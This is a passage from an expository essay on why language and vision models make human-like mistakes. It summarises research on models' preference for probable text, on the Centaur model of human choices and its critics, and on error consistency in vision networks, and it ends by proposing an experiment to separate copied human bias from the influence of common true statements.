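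*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) shows how strong this preference for likely text can be. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "qbt". It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same in both cases. People also rely on what is likely, as when they read a smudged word in a familiar phrase, but someone who counts along the alphabet one letter at a time has no reason to do worse on an odd sentence.

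Reasoning models are less prone to this weakness. When McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, it did much better than earlier models. It still made more mistakes and wrote longer reasoning when the answer was improbable. Models have improved a good deal since then. The digits of a long product are about as unpredictable as text can be, yet the best models in Mohsenvand's test got such products right. This suggests writing out the steps can largely overcome the preference for likely text, at least in arithmetic.

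### A model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur to reproduce human behaviour, including its mistakes. They trained one of Meta's Llama language models further on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed.

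Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) points out that the model can recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Centaur learned from its training what people choose in these experiments, but it did not acquire their limits.

A program can also predict a person's next choice without any account of why they make it. If someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times and usually stays with the same one for a while, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right most of the time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it had to make the choices itself rather than predict a person's next one.

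Centaur learned to reproduce many human choices without being designed like a brain, so copying people is a plausible explanation for the mistakes that ordinary language models share with them.

### Shared design or copied data

In vision, neither shared design nor copied text explains the results well. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test included three vision transformers of roughly the same size. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, had an error consistency with people of 0.45. DINOv2 and MAE both learned from pictures alone, but DINOv2 scored 0.44, while MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the pictures, scored only 0.19.

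DINOv2 came as close to people as CLIP did without training on any human text, so learning from text can't be necessary for that. MAE was far less human-like than DINOv2 despite its similar design, so the design isn't sufficient either. The result more likely depends on which pictures a network learns from and what it is trained to do with them. People may still have influenced DINOv2, because photographers choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle. The researchers also used labelled silhouettes to turn each network's activity into answers.

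In language, copying from human text is a more plausible explanation for shared mistakes, because models learn from sentences that people write and believe. But nobody has separated the effect of people's mistakes from the effect of true sentences being common.

To test whether networks make this mistake only because they copy it from people, researchers could train a transformer on text about an invented world. A program could make up several thousand animals, write true statements about them, and add arguments that it always labels correctly as valid or invalid. The researchers would then test the transformer on new invalid arguments, half of them with conclusions that are true in the invented world. If it accepted more of the arguments with true conclusions than of those with false ones, it could not have copied that mistake from people.

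The researchers would then make a second version of the text, in which the program wrongly marks believable arguments as valid about as often as people do. Any increase in the belief effect would measure how much a model copies. To test the role of design, they would train learners that are not neural networks, such as collections of decision trees, on both versions. If every learner trained on the error-free text made the mistake, the cause would be that true sentences are common in the text. If only the neural networks made it, the likelier cause would be their design or way of learning. That would support the similarity explanation, because the error-free text contains no mistakes to copy.
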